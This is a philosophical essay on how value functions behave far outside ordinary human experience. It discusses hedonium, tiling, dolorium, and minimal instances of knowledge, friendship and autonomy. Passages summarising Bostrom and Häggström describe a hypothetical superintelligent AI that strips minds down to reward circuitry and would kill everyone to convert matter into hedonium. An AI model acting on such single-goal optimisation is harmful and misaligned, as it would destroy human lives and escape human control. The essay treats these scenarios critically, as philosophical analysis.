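# Extrapolating value functions for goods far beyond familiar human levels

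## What a value function is, and how little familiar cases fix it

Moral philosophers ask what makes a life or a world good, and many also ask how good it is. A value function is a rule that answers the second question by assigning a number to any description of a life or world. People check such rules against cases they know. Most would agree that a year with more enjoyment is better than the same year with less, and would doubt a rule that denied this. But a rule also assigns numbers to cases nobody knows. Even if more pleasure is better within a human life, that leaves open whether a million times more pleasure is a million times better.

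The familiar range of a good is the levels, numbers and forms of it that occur in actual human lives, and people formed their judgements about goods inside that range. Extrapolation means applying a value function to cases outside it. Sometimes this goes visibly wrong, and the function ranks at or near the top a world that lacks most of what people care about. Such a world is a degenerate extreme. A small example can be built from Hurka's *Value Theory*. Suppose that a desire together with its satisfaction is good, and that satisfying a more intense desire is better. People should then cultivate intense desires that cannot fail, such as the desire that grass be green or that two plus two equal four, and a world full of people who intensely want grass to be green would score very well. Most desire theorists avoid this result by holding that the value lies in the desired thing, and that the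 desire is only a condition for that value.

"A million times better" also needs a definition. *No easy eutopia* defines an ideal future as more than twice as good as another future if and only if a fifty-fifty gamble between the ideal future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Similarly, one life is a million times better than another if a one-in-a-million chance of the first life, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as the second for certain. The essay acknowledges that not every reasonable moral view allows such comparisons. On views that do, calling one life a million times better than another is a substantial commitment.

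### Which goods, and how they leave the familiar range

The goods at issue are intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes these as good for their own sake, whereas other things are good only because of their relation to something else. Money and medicine, for example, are good as means. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker argues that five things are good for a person in their own right: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, and autonomy, which he defines as having important options and choosing among them using value judgements one has thought over at least once. Other lists are much longer, such as William Frankena's, which includes peace, beauty, adventure and a good reputation. Hedonists accept only pleasure, and hold that well-being consists in pleasures minus pains. Pluralists accept several goods,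 so their value functions need several inputs and some way of trading one against another.

Hooker tests whether a candidate good belongs on the list by comparing two lives for the same person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of that good. If that life is better for her, he asks whether the good itself explains this or whether some other good that came with it does. He argues that significant achievement passes because it can come at the expense of pleasure and friendship, and because a person may achieve something without ever finding out and so get no pleasure from it.

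This is a sensible test for what belongs on the list. As evidence for a value function, though, it shows only that more of a good is better, other things being equal. It doesn't show how much better, or whether the gain continues at the same rate at levels that no human life reaches.

A good can leave the familiar range in five ways. Hurka says that hedonists measure pleasure by number, duration and intensity, and each of these can exceed anything in human experience. A pleasure might be far more intense than any a person has felt, an ordinary pleasure might last a million years, or pleasures of ordinary strength and length might occur in more beings than have ever lived. A good can also be much smaller than the familiar cases. Hooker ranks knowledge of the basic truths of physics above knowledge of the batting averages of middling players thirty-three years ago, but any definition of knowledge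 will also include something very small that only just meets it. Finally, one good can occur without the others. G. E. Moore tested whether something is intrinsically good by asking whether it would be good if it existed in complete isolation. He thought it absurd to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. A single case can depart from the familiar in several of these ways at once, as would hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

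"A million times more" is clearer for duration and number, where it means a count of years or beings, than for intensity. Hurka reports the view that people can rank very different pleasures by their pleasantness, much as they can rank sounds of different pitch and timbre by loudness. A ranking gives an order but no multiples, so someone who asks about pleasure a million times as intense needs to explain the scale. Measures of happiness that agree in ordinary lives may also diverge at the extremes.

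Valuing a good in isolation is also difficult because, according to Moore's principle of organic unities, a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of what its parts would be worth alone. Hurka sees an example in John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures, on which reading poetry without enjoyment has little value, as does mere enjoyment, but the two together have a great deal. If Mill was right, a function fitted to lives in which pleasure comes with other goods will badly overrate pleasure by itself.

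### Three functions that agree about ordinary lives

A worked example shows how much room ordinary judgements leave. Let x be the level of some good, on a scale where ordinary lives fall between 0 and 1, and take three value functions:

- V = x
- V = 100x/(100 + x)
- V = x(1 − x/200)

The first is a straight line. The second is bounded, meaning it approaches a ceiling, of 100 in this case, and never passes it. The third rises until x reaches 100, then falls, and turns negative beyond 200.

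| Level x | V = x | V = 100x/(100 + x) | V = x(1 − x/200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | −4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 100 | about −5 billion |

For every x up to 1, the three functions agree within 1 per cent, and nobody judges lives that finely. They also all rise throughout the ordinary range, so they correctly rank any two ordinary lives in comparisons of Hooker's kind. But their values at x = 1,000,000 are very different. On the straight line, a one-in-a-thousand chance of life at x = 1,000,000 is a thousand times better than a certain life at x = 1. On the bounded function, the same gamble is worse than the certain life, and would remain worse however high x went, because no level of x could compensate for a chance much below one in a hundred. On the third function, life at x = 1,000,000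 is so bad that a one-in-five-billion risk of it would cancel the whole value of a life at x = 1.

The same thing happens with two goods. Suppose one rule gives the value of a life as p + k, where p is pleasure and k is knowledge, and another gives it as twice the square root of p times k. The rules agree within 1 per cent when the lower level is at least four-fifths of the higher. For someone with a million units of pleasure and no knowledge, the first rule gives a million and the second gives zero. Ordinary life helps somewhat more here, because some people have plenty of pleasure and not much knowledge, and we can ask how well their lives go, though nobody has a million units of either.

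*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) treats this as the same problem scientists face when they fit a curve to measurements. Moral intuitions are the data, moral theories are the candidate curves, and sources of error push the intuitions away from the truth. Infinitely many curves pass through any consistent set of points, so fit alone cannot select one. On Beckstead's Bayesian account, a theory's credibility depends on how probable it makes the data and on how plausible it was beforehand, and that prior plausibility comes from background beliefs, standards such as simplicity, and hunches. The three functions make the data from ordinary lives almost equally probable, so something other than those data must decide between them.

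Simplicity is one possible criterion for choosing between these functions. It favours V = x, because each of the others contains a number, 100 or 200, that doesn't come from any ordinary life. How much simplicity should count is disputed. Beckstead notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that it is a virtue in moral theory. Hurka sees no persuasive reason to prefer simple and austere theories of value when they are less intuitively credible, though he is thinking more about the number of goods on the list than the shape of a curve. Carlsmith asks why anyone would fit a curve at all if doing so doesn't lead towards an objective moral truth. One could instead go with one's gut in each case. That works well enough for ordinary lives, but at x = 1,000,000 a person would have only their gut reaction to rely on.

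General principles might also settle the shape of the value function. Huemer (2008) argues in *Revisionary intuitionism* that abstract, formal intuitions about value often survive sceptical attack better than intuitions about concrete situations, and so deserve more weight than most of them. One such principle would be enough: if each further equal amount of a good adds the same value as the last, then V = x. Beckstead defends a principle of this form for history as a whole, which he calls Period Independence: the value of an additional good period does not depend on how many good periods there have already been. If there is also no limit in principle to the number of such periods, value has no ceiling. But he finds that this makes what one ought to do depend almost entirely on remote chances of infinite value, which he calls very implausible. In practice, he recommends using whichever approach,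 bounded or unbounded, gives plausible results in the context. So even people who adopt a principle for its abstract appeal end up testing it against judgements about extreme cases.

### Blaming the function or blaming the reaction

The remaining option is to judge the extreme case directly, by looking at the world that the function ranks highest and asking whether it seems good. If it seems repugnant, one can conclude that the function is wrong, or that the reaction is unreliable so far from the experience that formed it.

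Most of the argument over this choice concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Anyone who adds up the value of lives seems bound to accept it. Parfit (2016) reports the reply that the claim seems repugnant because people cannot adequately imagine the case. Broome (2004) makes that reply at length in *Weighing lives*, arguing that people acquire their moral intuitions in "homely interactions" with the few others they deal with, and that nobody has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions. He compares this to bridge-building. Early builders could judge a log by eye, but later builders using steel to span wide rivers had to calculate, and the cables of a sound suspension bridge look too thin. Broome concludes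 that we must rely on theory for very large numbers.

He adds that a bad bridge falls down, but nothing comparable ever reveals a mistake in moral theory. He offers this as a reason to build the theory carefully. It also weakens the analogy, since engineers trust their formulas because bridges built with them have stood, and no similar evidence has tested V = x at a million.

Huemer (2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion in *In defence of repugnance*. He argues that four lines of argument converge on it, that the opposition rests on a bare intuition open to several distorting influences, and that the theories built to avoid it have even more counterintuitive consequences.

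Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, answers the sceptics by extrapolating. He considers the claim that some number of minute-long, mildly annoying hangnail pains, each in a different person, would be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people think this is false, and Pummer grants that they cannot imagine such large numbers. He asks what they would think if they could. They are sure that the torture is worse than 4 years' worth of hangnail pain, and they are just as sure at 8, 16 or 128 years' worth. He argues that if their judgement were going to reverse at some larger amount, their confidence should start to fall before that point.

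Pummer also considers an extrapolation that points the other way. Ten thousand hangnail pains may seem worse than one second of torture, twenty thousand worse than two seconds, and so on at a constant ratio. He replies that many people lose confidence in this series once the torture lasts minutes or hours, well before the numbers become unimaginable. For those people the series does break down, but his own series is weaker than it looks. At ten thousand pains a second, two years of torture would be matched by some 630 billion hangnail pains, or about 1.2 million years' worth. The step from 4 years to 128 covers about a hundredth of one per cent of that distance. Pummer thinks that people can arguably imagine a full stadium in which each person has a year of such pains, which would take them a few per cent of the way. Moving so little of the way would probably not change anyone's confidence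 noticeably. In the terms of the worked example, his series fits a function with a ceiling on the total badness of hangnails, and the rival series fits a straight line. Steady confidence over the range people can imagine is hardly any help in choosing between the two functions.

The psychological evidence is contested too. Mogensen (2022) reviews findings that sceptics cite as reasons to distrust intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion. These include people's diminishing sensitivity to deaths as the number rises, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and people's stronger response to a single victim than to a group. He argues that none of these findings justifies the distrust.

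Beckstead gives a more general account of when a counterexample should lead us to reject a theory. A counterexample is strongest when the theory's proponents did not intend the implication, when the case is unlike those they had in mind, and when the case is an ordinary one, or close to one, about which people have firm opinions. His example is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare. It implies that adding many people to a hell makes it better if they suffer slightly less than those already there. The theory's proponents had been thinking of people who were well off, and everyone is confident that extra lives of suffering make things worse. Repugnant results far outside the familiar range usually have the first two features but lack the third. Many variations on one such result add little to the case against a theory if a single bias lies behind all of them, just as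 repeated readings from a miscalibrated compass will settle on the wrong direction.

Still, a person who discards her horror at x = 1,000,000 as worthless gains no evidence for the straight line, and must argue for it on other grounds, as Huemer does. The complaint about large numbers also applies only to some unfamiliar cases, namely vast populations and very long lives. It doesn't apply to Moore's world of pleasure without knowledge or love, or to the smallest thing that counts as knowledge, because there is nothing to count in either case. Dismissing reactions to those cases requires a different reason for distrusting them.

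## Hedonium: the most pleasure from each unit of matter

Hedonium is much like Moore's thought experiment of a world containing only pleasure, but treated as an engineering problem. Classical hedonistic utilitarianism uses a value function on which only pleasure is good, only pain is bad, and twice as much pleasure is twice as good. In ordinary circumstances, following it mostly means making one another's lives happier. But an agent able to rearrange planets and stars might be able to use all that matter to produce far more pleasure than happy people do.

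### Orgasmium, utilitronium, hedonium

The ambition to maximise pleasure is older than the term "hedonium". In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth hoped that social science would one day rest on a single maximum principle, as physics did, with souls realising "the maximum energy of pleasure".

"Orgasmium" and "utilitronium" are recent coinages. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, were using both by January 2011, when they debated whether the site's wiki should treat them as one topic. One contributor wanted them kept apart, arguing that utilitronium serves its maker's goals and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium has to experience something. *Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, credits the word "hedonium" to Carl Shulman. His essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*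 (2012), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, uses it for "computronium", or highly developed computing hardware, that has been optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy.

LessWrong now treats orgasmium and hedonium as synonyms. Some writers also use "utilitronium" to mean hedonium, while others, according to the EA Forum's entry, use it to mean whatever a given utilitarian theory takes to be the ultimate bearer of value. In this second sense, a preference utilitarian's utilitronium would be matter arranged to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

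Definitions of hedonium also differ in the resources they measure pleasure against. Shulman counts pleasure per unit of energy, while the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, counts it per kilogram and second. A slow computer that uses less energy per step than a faster one may therefore produce more pleasure per unit of energy but less per kilogram and second. LessWrong's definition also specifies a homogeneous substance "with limited consciousness". Shulman and Häggström define hedonium only by its output, so their definitions alone don't establish that it would be uniform or have a limited mind.

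### Why the best arrangement repeats itself

The argument for uniformity is short. Suppose an agent controls a fixed stock of matter, M kilograms, and can arrange it in various patterns. Pattern 1 yields r₁ units of pleasure per kilogram over the time available, pattern 2 yields r₂, and so on. If the agent puts m₁ kilograms into pattern 1 and m₂ into pattern 2, total pleasure is

r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + …, where m₁ + m₂ + … = M.

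Let r₁ be the highest rate. Moving a kilogram from pattern 2 to pattern 1 then adds r₁ − r₂, however much of pattern 1 already exists. The agent should therefore keep moving matter until all of it is in pattern 1, for a total of r₁M. This is tiling, and it happens however small the gap between the rates is. If the rates are 10, 9.9 and 9, all the matter still goes into the first pattern.

Diminishing returns within each kind of experience would change the answer. If each kind contributed only the square root of the pleasure it contained, the best division of matter among those three patterns would be about 34.6, 34.3 and 31.1 per cent. A ceiling on the value of total pleasure would not change the answer, because the bounded function V = 100x/(100 + x) always rises with x, so the arrangement with the most pleasure still has the highest value. The ceiling makes an agent less willing to gamble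 for a larger total, but the agent will still tile if doing so is certain to produce that total. To avoid tiling, a value function must give less weight to further copies of the same thing or require other goods alongside pleasure, though this does not settle whether repetition makes a world worse.

The stock of matter is not quite fixed either, since an agent can collect more. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) explains the "shockwave" as a hypothetical obligation to launch self-replicating spacecraft called von Neumann probes. These would spread bliss-optimised matter at close to the speed of light through the galaxy, then the local cluster and supercluster, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. Hedonists would not have to choose a pattern before launch. In a later post on Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman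 estimates that adding instructions to produce welfare eventually might increase the data a probe carries by a billionth and slow its travel by a trillionth. The instructions could even be to wait for orders sent after the probes.

### What the optimiser leaves out

The argument for a limited mind comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is hedonism. It builds computronium and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. At this point, the minds could be very happy people. But every mental faculty uses resources, so the AI looks for ways to use fewer resources and get as much pleasure as possible from what it has.

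Bostrom suggests that an AI maximising pleasure might simulate only the reward circuitry, leaving out faculties that pleasure does not require, such as memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It might also simulate that circuitry coarsely, omitting the lower-level workings of neurons. Where the same computation recurs often, it could look up a stored answer. Finally, many minds could share most of their machinery. If a thousand minds shared 99 per cent of it, running them all would take about as much computing power as running eleven separate minds.

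The AI saves matter only in ways that preserve pleasure by its own definition. That definition was presumably based on animals that have reward circuitry and also perceive, remember and act. For such animals, a definition that mentions only the circuitry would seldom go wrong, because the other capacities are always present too. The AI removes those capacities and checks the result against the definition alone. If pleasure disappeared at the second step, the AI would still go on to the third, and its count of total pleasure would keep rising. When minds share machinery, the definition must also specify whether a thousand overlapping minds have a thousand pleasures or something closer to one, a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary brains.

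### How intense the best unit would be

*The potatium shockwave* (Philip Trammell, 2019) argues that hedonium, which people usually picture as ecstatic, might be mediocre. It considers self-replicating robots that produce pleasant experiences on one planet after another, and assumes that each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last (convex costs). The robots would then do better to produce middling experiences on each planet and move on than to stay and perfect them.

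A toy model shows the mechanism. Let an experience of intensity w cost F + w², where F is the fixed cost of having any mind there at all. Pleasure per unit of cost is w/(F + w²). This is low for very faint experiences, because nearly all the spending goes on F, and low for very intense ones, because w² grows so fast. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at w = √F, where the agent spends exactly as much on intensity as on the fixed cost. The ratio at the peak is 1/(2√F). With a budget of a million units:

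| Fixed cost F | Best intensity w | Cost of each experience | Number of experiences | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 million | 5 million |

When F is 100, spending the whole budget on a single experience would give it an intensity of about 1,000, a fiftieth of the combined total from the 5,000 milder experiences. As F falls, the optimal experience becomes less intense and total pleasure rises. Bostrom's economies mostly lower F, because they remove the parts of a mind that use the same resources however good it feels. So if the resources an experience needs are convex in its intensity, stripping down the mind also weakens its pleasure, and the universe fills with an enormous number of barely pleasant experiences.

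The best intensity depends on how the resources an experience needs grow with its intensity. If they grew as F + w, the ratio w/(F + w) would keep rising, so the agent should make each experience as intense as it could. The same holds if more intense experiences need no extra resources. HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce's website, makes a claim of this kind, that "heavenly" virtual worlds inherently need no more computation or neural energy than hellish or mediocre ones. Even if the curve is slightly convex, the best intensity can be very high. With F at 100 and resources growing as F + w^1.1, it is about 530 instead of 10. Nobody has built a mind of this sort, so we have no measurements to determine which curve is right.

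The result also depends on the scale for intensity, which ordinary judgements don't settle. Suppose we measure intensity by u = w² instead of w. The energy required is then F + u, which rises linearly with u, and if value is proportional to u, the agent should choose ecstasy after all. The physical facts are the same on both scales, but doubling w makes an experience twice as good on the first and four times as good on the second. A hedonist has to choose between them before working out which design gives the most pleasure per joule. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen finds that intuitions conflict on whether all pleasures and pains fit one quantitative scale, but argues that they do, as opposite sides of a single hedonic dimension along which experiences vary. This would let a hedonist rank experiences, but would not by itself establish how many times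 better one is than another.

But Trammell adds that when time is finite, spreading out brings diminishing returns, and the robots would generally improve each place more. In the toy model too, a hedonist with plenty of energy but no room for more experiences should make the existing ones stronger. Suppose F is 1 and the budget is still a million, but there is room for only a thousand experiences. Each then gets a thousand units of resources and reaches an intensity of about 32. With unlimited room, the best intensity would be 1.

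### Whether pain costs the same

An agent that could make hedonium could also make what Shulman calls dolorium, computronium optimised for the most pain per unit of energy. He points out that life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's output and generates pleasure and pain far less densely than technology could. If civilisations spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of their resources on either substance, the lives of humans and animals would barely affect a hedonist's total. That total would be roughly the amount of hedonium times H, the pleasure from each unit of energy, minus the amount of dolorium times D, the pain from each unit.

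Shulman expects by default that H = D. The worst human pains do seem stronger than the best pleasures, but he attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex increases it, so natural selection favored making the injury feel worse than the sex feels good. That asymmetry doesn't apply to a designer who sets pleasure or pain to its maximum. Other requirements, such as access to conscious reflection and links to memory and decision-making, seem to him equally demanding for both. If he is right, the future is good by hedonist standards as long as it contains moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and he thinks quite weak benevolence could achieve that.

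Whether H equals D can determine whether the balance is positive or negative. Suppose 60 per cent of the relevant resources go to hedonium and 40 per cent to dolorium. The balance is clearly positive if H = D, but clearly negative if D is twice H.

In a comment on Shulman's essay, Gwern objected on grounds of entropy that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant states may be rarer and harder to maintain than painful ones. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to malfunction, but artificial minds need not link the two. Gwern replied that this works only for minds cut off from their surroundings. If a mind has accurate information about the world and wants the world to be a certain way, satisfying it takes as much effort as arranging the world that way. This seems right, and it means that H = D is most plausible for the most isolated kind of hedonium, whose pleasure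 is not about anything.

Others doubt that pleasure and pain have equal extremes. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, accepts that beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than any human, and discusses the claims about efficiency, intensity and symmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, raises the possibility that people mainly seek relief from needs and desires, in which case there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Such a view limits how pleasant hedonium could be, but perhaps not how painful dolorium could be.

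Shulman replies that people who care more about the worst pains than the best pleasures have felt something close to those pains but nothing close to those pleasures. He suspects that someone who had experienced both extremes would be less inclined to give pain more weight. That may be true, but nobody has reported what hedonium feels like, and evolution's failure to produce a pleasure as strong as the worst pain is weak evidence that such a pleasure is possible.

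### Whether the stripped process feels anything

All of this assumes that something in the computronium still feels pleasure. Stuart Armstrong disputed that assumption in 2015 with what he called hedonium's semantic problem. He starts with an obviously inadequate design, a program that has a variable named "My_happiness" set to its maximum and repeats to itself that it has ultimate happiness. This happiness is only a label, because if English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same words would mean that the program has ultimate suffering, even though nothing in it had changed.

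Armstrong concludes that the symbols in a mind need grounding, meaning a connection with reality tight enough to rule out rival interpretations. As evidence of grounding, he looks at whether the agent can predict things, whether its concepts fit together in a way that allows only one sensible reading, and whether each concept behaves as it should without the programmers having written that behaviour in. By this standard, if a blissful state builds on the memory of an earlier joy, the program must actually store, retrieve and use memories, because a memory module that never runs is no better than a label. If the state includes expecting something good, that expectation has to be open to surprise, yet in a process that runs identically trillions of times, each expectation is either right every time or wrong every time.

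Bostrom's ways of saving resources seem to be the kind Armstrong rules out. Dropping memory removes the process that would ground a memory, and looking up a stored answer replaces an activity with a record of one. Armstrong's best case is very different, with large numbers of complex, varied agents who explore, interact and are extremely happy. He says he would probably not object to that, though he is unsure "hedonium" is the right name for it.

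Kaj Sotala replied that Armstrong had conflated what a process needs to have meaning or intelligence with the minimum needed to experience happiness, which may be quite different. He cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose conditions for conscious experience include that a representation be available throughout the system, that the subject experience it as present, and that it form part of a wider situation. None of these requires much intelligence. Sotala allowed that the conditions might demand more complexity than enthusiasts assume, but said this would limit how densely pleasure could be packed into the universe, without preventing anyone from making hedonium. He thought an animal-level mind could probably be just as happy as a human one. Armstrong answered that the minimum lies above the human level, because it includes both a mind and an environment rich enough for that mind to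 deal with.

Sotala's argument is the stronger one, at least if pleasure is a feeling. A warm bath feels good without representing anything much, and renaming the feeling wouldn't turn it into pain. Armstrong's argument does work against programs whose only sign of happiness is what they print about themselves. It is also relevant to richer pleasures, such as pride or nostalgia, which are about something. But not everyone thinks that pleasure is simply a feeling. On one leading account, a sensation is a pleasure only if the one who has it wants to be having it. A process with reward circuitry but no desires would then have no pleasures, however active the circuitry.

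If complexity turns out to be necessary, each unit needs a larger mind, which means a larger F in the toy model. Raising F a hundredfold makes the best unit ten times as intense and cuts total pleasure to a tenth. A universe tiled with elaborate minds would therefore hold less pleasure than its planners had hoped, in fewer and more intense experiences, but a hedonist would still count far more pleasure there than on Earth.

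### Judging it from inside and from outside

If hedonium is possible and feels pleasure, a hedonist can simply accept that it would be the best use of matter. Hedonists who take this view argue that people who recoil are reacting to images of vats, wires or grey sludge, which are not part of the experience. HedWeb makes this point about the virtual paradises it proposes, which evoke distasteful images although, by its reckoning, they maximise welfare. Qualia Computing suggests that utilitronium would presumably feel more sublime than sexual bliss.

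Carlsmith, who says he is not a hedonist, makes the most eloquent case for hedonium. He thinks casual scorn for optimal pleasure is foolish, because anyone who could experience hedonium would find it "something oceanic, titanic, breathtaking", full of life, laughter, victory and love. This is a fair answer to the complaint that hedonium sounds boring, but it describes a very intense experience in a fairly complete mind. If each increase in intensity takes more resources than the last, and minds take few resources to create, the most efficient unit is a pleasure too faint for anyone experiencing it to call titanic. It is also uncertain how much of victory or love a process could experience if it cannot remember a contest or recognise another person.

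Some hedonists claim to have evidence that doesn't come from judging lives. They say that we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure, much as we are with the redness of a ripe tomato as it looks to us, and that we have no such access to the value of anything else. If so, they would not be extrapolating from familiar cases, because they could observe the value itself. Carlsmith rejects the argument. Through direct acquaintance, if it exists, a person learns what pleasure is like, which is one more fact about how things are. Whether pleasure matters, or is the only thing that does, remains open. Even someone who disagreed with him would have been acquainted only with ordinary human pleasures, which couldn't show that a pleasure a thousand times stronger is a thousand times better.

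*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that hedonists may also rely on misleading pictures. When its author tries to find a universe of simulated happy lives attractive, the lives that come to mind are basically human ones, in which people meet, learn things, make art and pursue goals. Maximising pleasure gives no reason to expect such lives. It might take less computation to simulate someone accepting a marriage proposal, on a loop, without the relationship that led up to it. Interaction between minds also adds to the computation. In an online game, a hundred players who never meet need only a hundred connections to the server, but if they all interact, they also need links between 4,950 pairs. So the efficient future may consist of solitary minds, or of a butterfly's delight in a marigold, repeated endlessly.

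A hedonist could reply that pleasure might turn out to require consciousness, and that consciousness might require something like a human life, in which case the two futures would be the same. The post answers that this reply concedes the point, because anyone who would be dismayed to learn that the futures differ, and would then prefer the lives, already cares about something besides pleasure. It compares such a person to someone who says that GDP is what ultimately matters but would stop pursuing it wherever it ceased to track welfare. One could instead say that pleasure counts only within a life, but one would then have to explain what the life contributes, which may well be another good. This restriction might also exclude the pleasures of some animals.

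This is a good argument against people who favour hedonism because they like the idea of vast numbers of happy lives, but not against someone who pictures the looped moment accurately and still approves. Rejecting hedonism also does not make hedonium worthless. Most pluralists agree that pleasure is good in itself (Pummer 2017), so they can grant hedonium some value and dispute how much.

To have grounds for confidence about the value of a galaxy of hedonium, a person needs an opinion about the value of a single unit. One can compare a unit that runs for one second, with no memory before or after it, with a second of a good human life. A hedonist will say that the unit is better if it is more pleasant. Someone who thinks pleasure gets most of its value from being combined with other goods, as Moore's principle of organic unities allows, will say that the unit is worth very little. On that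 view, multiplying the unit by the number of atoms in a galaxy makes the total large only if the value of copies adds up without limit.

### Leaving one galaxy out

In one scenario Häggström discusses, hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover this and act on it. A superintelligent AI would then turn as much matter as it could into hedonium. It would kill everyone, because human brains produce little pleasure per kilogram. If the theory were true but not every intelligent agent would act on it, people might be able to choose the AI's values. They would then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

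Häggström reports what he calls an astonishing compromise, which Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence*. People would let almost all of the accessible universe become hedonium and keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. In comments on his site, Pearce describes a similar arrangement, with a sphere of sentient agents surrounded by a sea of hedonium. He expects negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering, and most preference utilitarians to be indifferent to the surrounding hedonium. Classical utilitarians may have to insist on it.

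On the linear function, the preserve is a mistake even though it gives up only about one part in a hundred billion of the pleasure. The reasoning that moved the last kilogram into pattern 1 also applies to the last galaxy, and a galaxy of hedonium is worth vastly more on that function than any civilisation that could live there. To defend the compromise, one must argue that the value of pleasure levels off, or that hedonism deserves only part of one's confidence and so should get only part of the universe. But a person who gives other theories equal weight will wonder why those theories should get only one galaxy. The division looks reasonable if a civilisation gains little from having more than one galaxy while pleasure keeps adding value at a constant rate. If civilisations also keep getting better with more room, or if hedonium is worth very little, the compromise fills a hundred billion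 galaxies with hedonium when people could have lived in them.

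## The smallest instance of knowledge, friendship, autonomy or consciousness

A pluralist who adds knowledge, friendship and autonomy to pleasure on the list of goods still faces a version of the problem that leads to a universe of hedonium. An agent maximising these goods needs a definition of each, and every definition has a minimal instance, the smallest or least resource-intensive thing that still meets it. The reasoning that reduced a happy person to some reward circuitry therefore applies equally to a friend or a scholar.

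A longer list of goods doesn't necessarily make the resulting world more varied either. If the value function simply adds the goods together, the agent still fills the world with copies of one pattern, and the longer list only gives it more patterns to choose from.

### Counting facts, friends and options

A traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose every item of knowledge counts equally. A mind that can count knows that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 2, and so on without end. Anyone who knows 20 independent facts can also join them into 2²⁰ − 1 combinations, and so has 1,048,575 items of knowledge without learning anything more. The way to get the most knowledge from the fewest resources would therefore be to build a small memory with a rule for joining sentences, though it would understand almost nothing and would never have wondered about anything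 it knows. We could refuse to count the combinations, but then we would need a rule for when two facts are separate, which we don't need when we judge that a physicist knows more than her students.

If friendship is mutual affection, its minimal instance is a pair of minds that can each represent the other and feel fond of it. They have no history together and never help each other, and neither would notice if the other were replaced. Larger groups need fewer resources per friendship. Suppose each mind takes a units of resources and each bond takes b. A group of n minds that all like one another contains n(n − 1)/2 friendships, so each friendship takes 2a/(n − 1) + b units. With a at 100 and b at 1, that is 201 units in an isolated pair, 3 in a group of 101, and 1.02 in a group of 10,001. In large groups the bond itself takes up nearly all of the remaining resources, so the agent has reason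 to look for the least demanding form of affection that still counts. In ordinary life friendship takes time, so people can't have ten thousand friends, and the number they do have is a tolerable guide to something valuable.

Autonomy, understood as the number of options a person has, takes fewer resources to produce than either knowledge or friendship. A panel of 266 on-off switches has about 10⁸⁰ settings, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. On this definition, a mind that spends its existence choosing a setting has vastly more autonomy than someone choosing a career, even if the switches aren't connected to anything. Hooker's stricter definition excludes the panel because it requires important options and some reflection on one's values. But an agent can't apply that definition without another function that scores how important options are, and thinking a value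 over once is enough to meet the reflection requirement.

It may be that none of these devices really has beliefs, affection or choices. A stricter account of belief would make the smallest knower bigger, but there would still be a smallest knower, and the agent would build that instead.

### Weighting by reach and structure

A better repair is to weight the instances. Hurka describes knowledge and achievement as two ways for a mind and the world to match, since in knowledge a belief fits the world and in achievement the world comes to fit a goal. He finds in many writers the view that the most valuable knowledge covers a wide range of places, times and objects, and explains many other things the person knows, as a physical law does. The most valuable goals similarly extend over times and people and require achieving many smaller goals along the way, which favours political achievements and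 plans for a whole life.

These weights deal with the mind that merely counts. To see whether they have extremes of their own, let each belief be worth 1, plus 1 for every other belief it explains, whether directly or through intermediate steps:

| Arrangement of 1,000 beliefs | Simple count | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| No belief explains another | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One law explains the other 999 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
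| Each belief explains the next | 1,000 | 500,500 |

The long chain scores far higher. Someone who watches a thousand dominoes fall, and knows that each one fell because the previous one hit it, has such a chain, and scores about 250 times as much as someone who knows one law that explains 999 phenomena. Counting only direct explanations removes this advantage, but both people then score 1,999, so the weights no longer reward depth. Extreme reach is also easy to achieve, since the belief that everything is identical to itself covers every object at every time.

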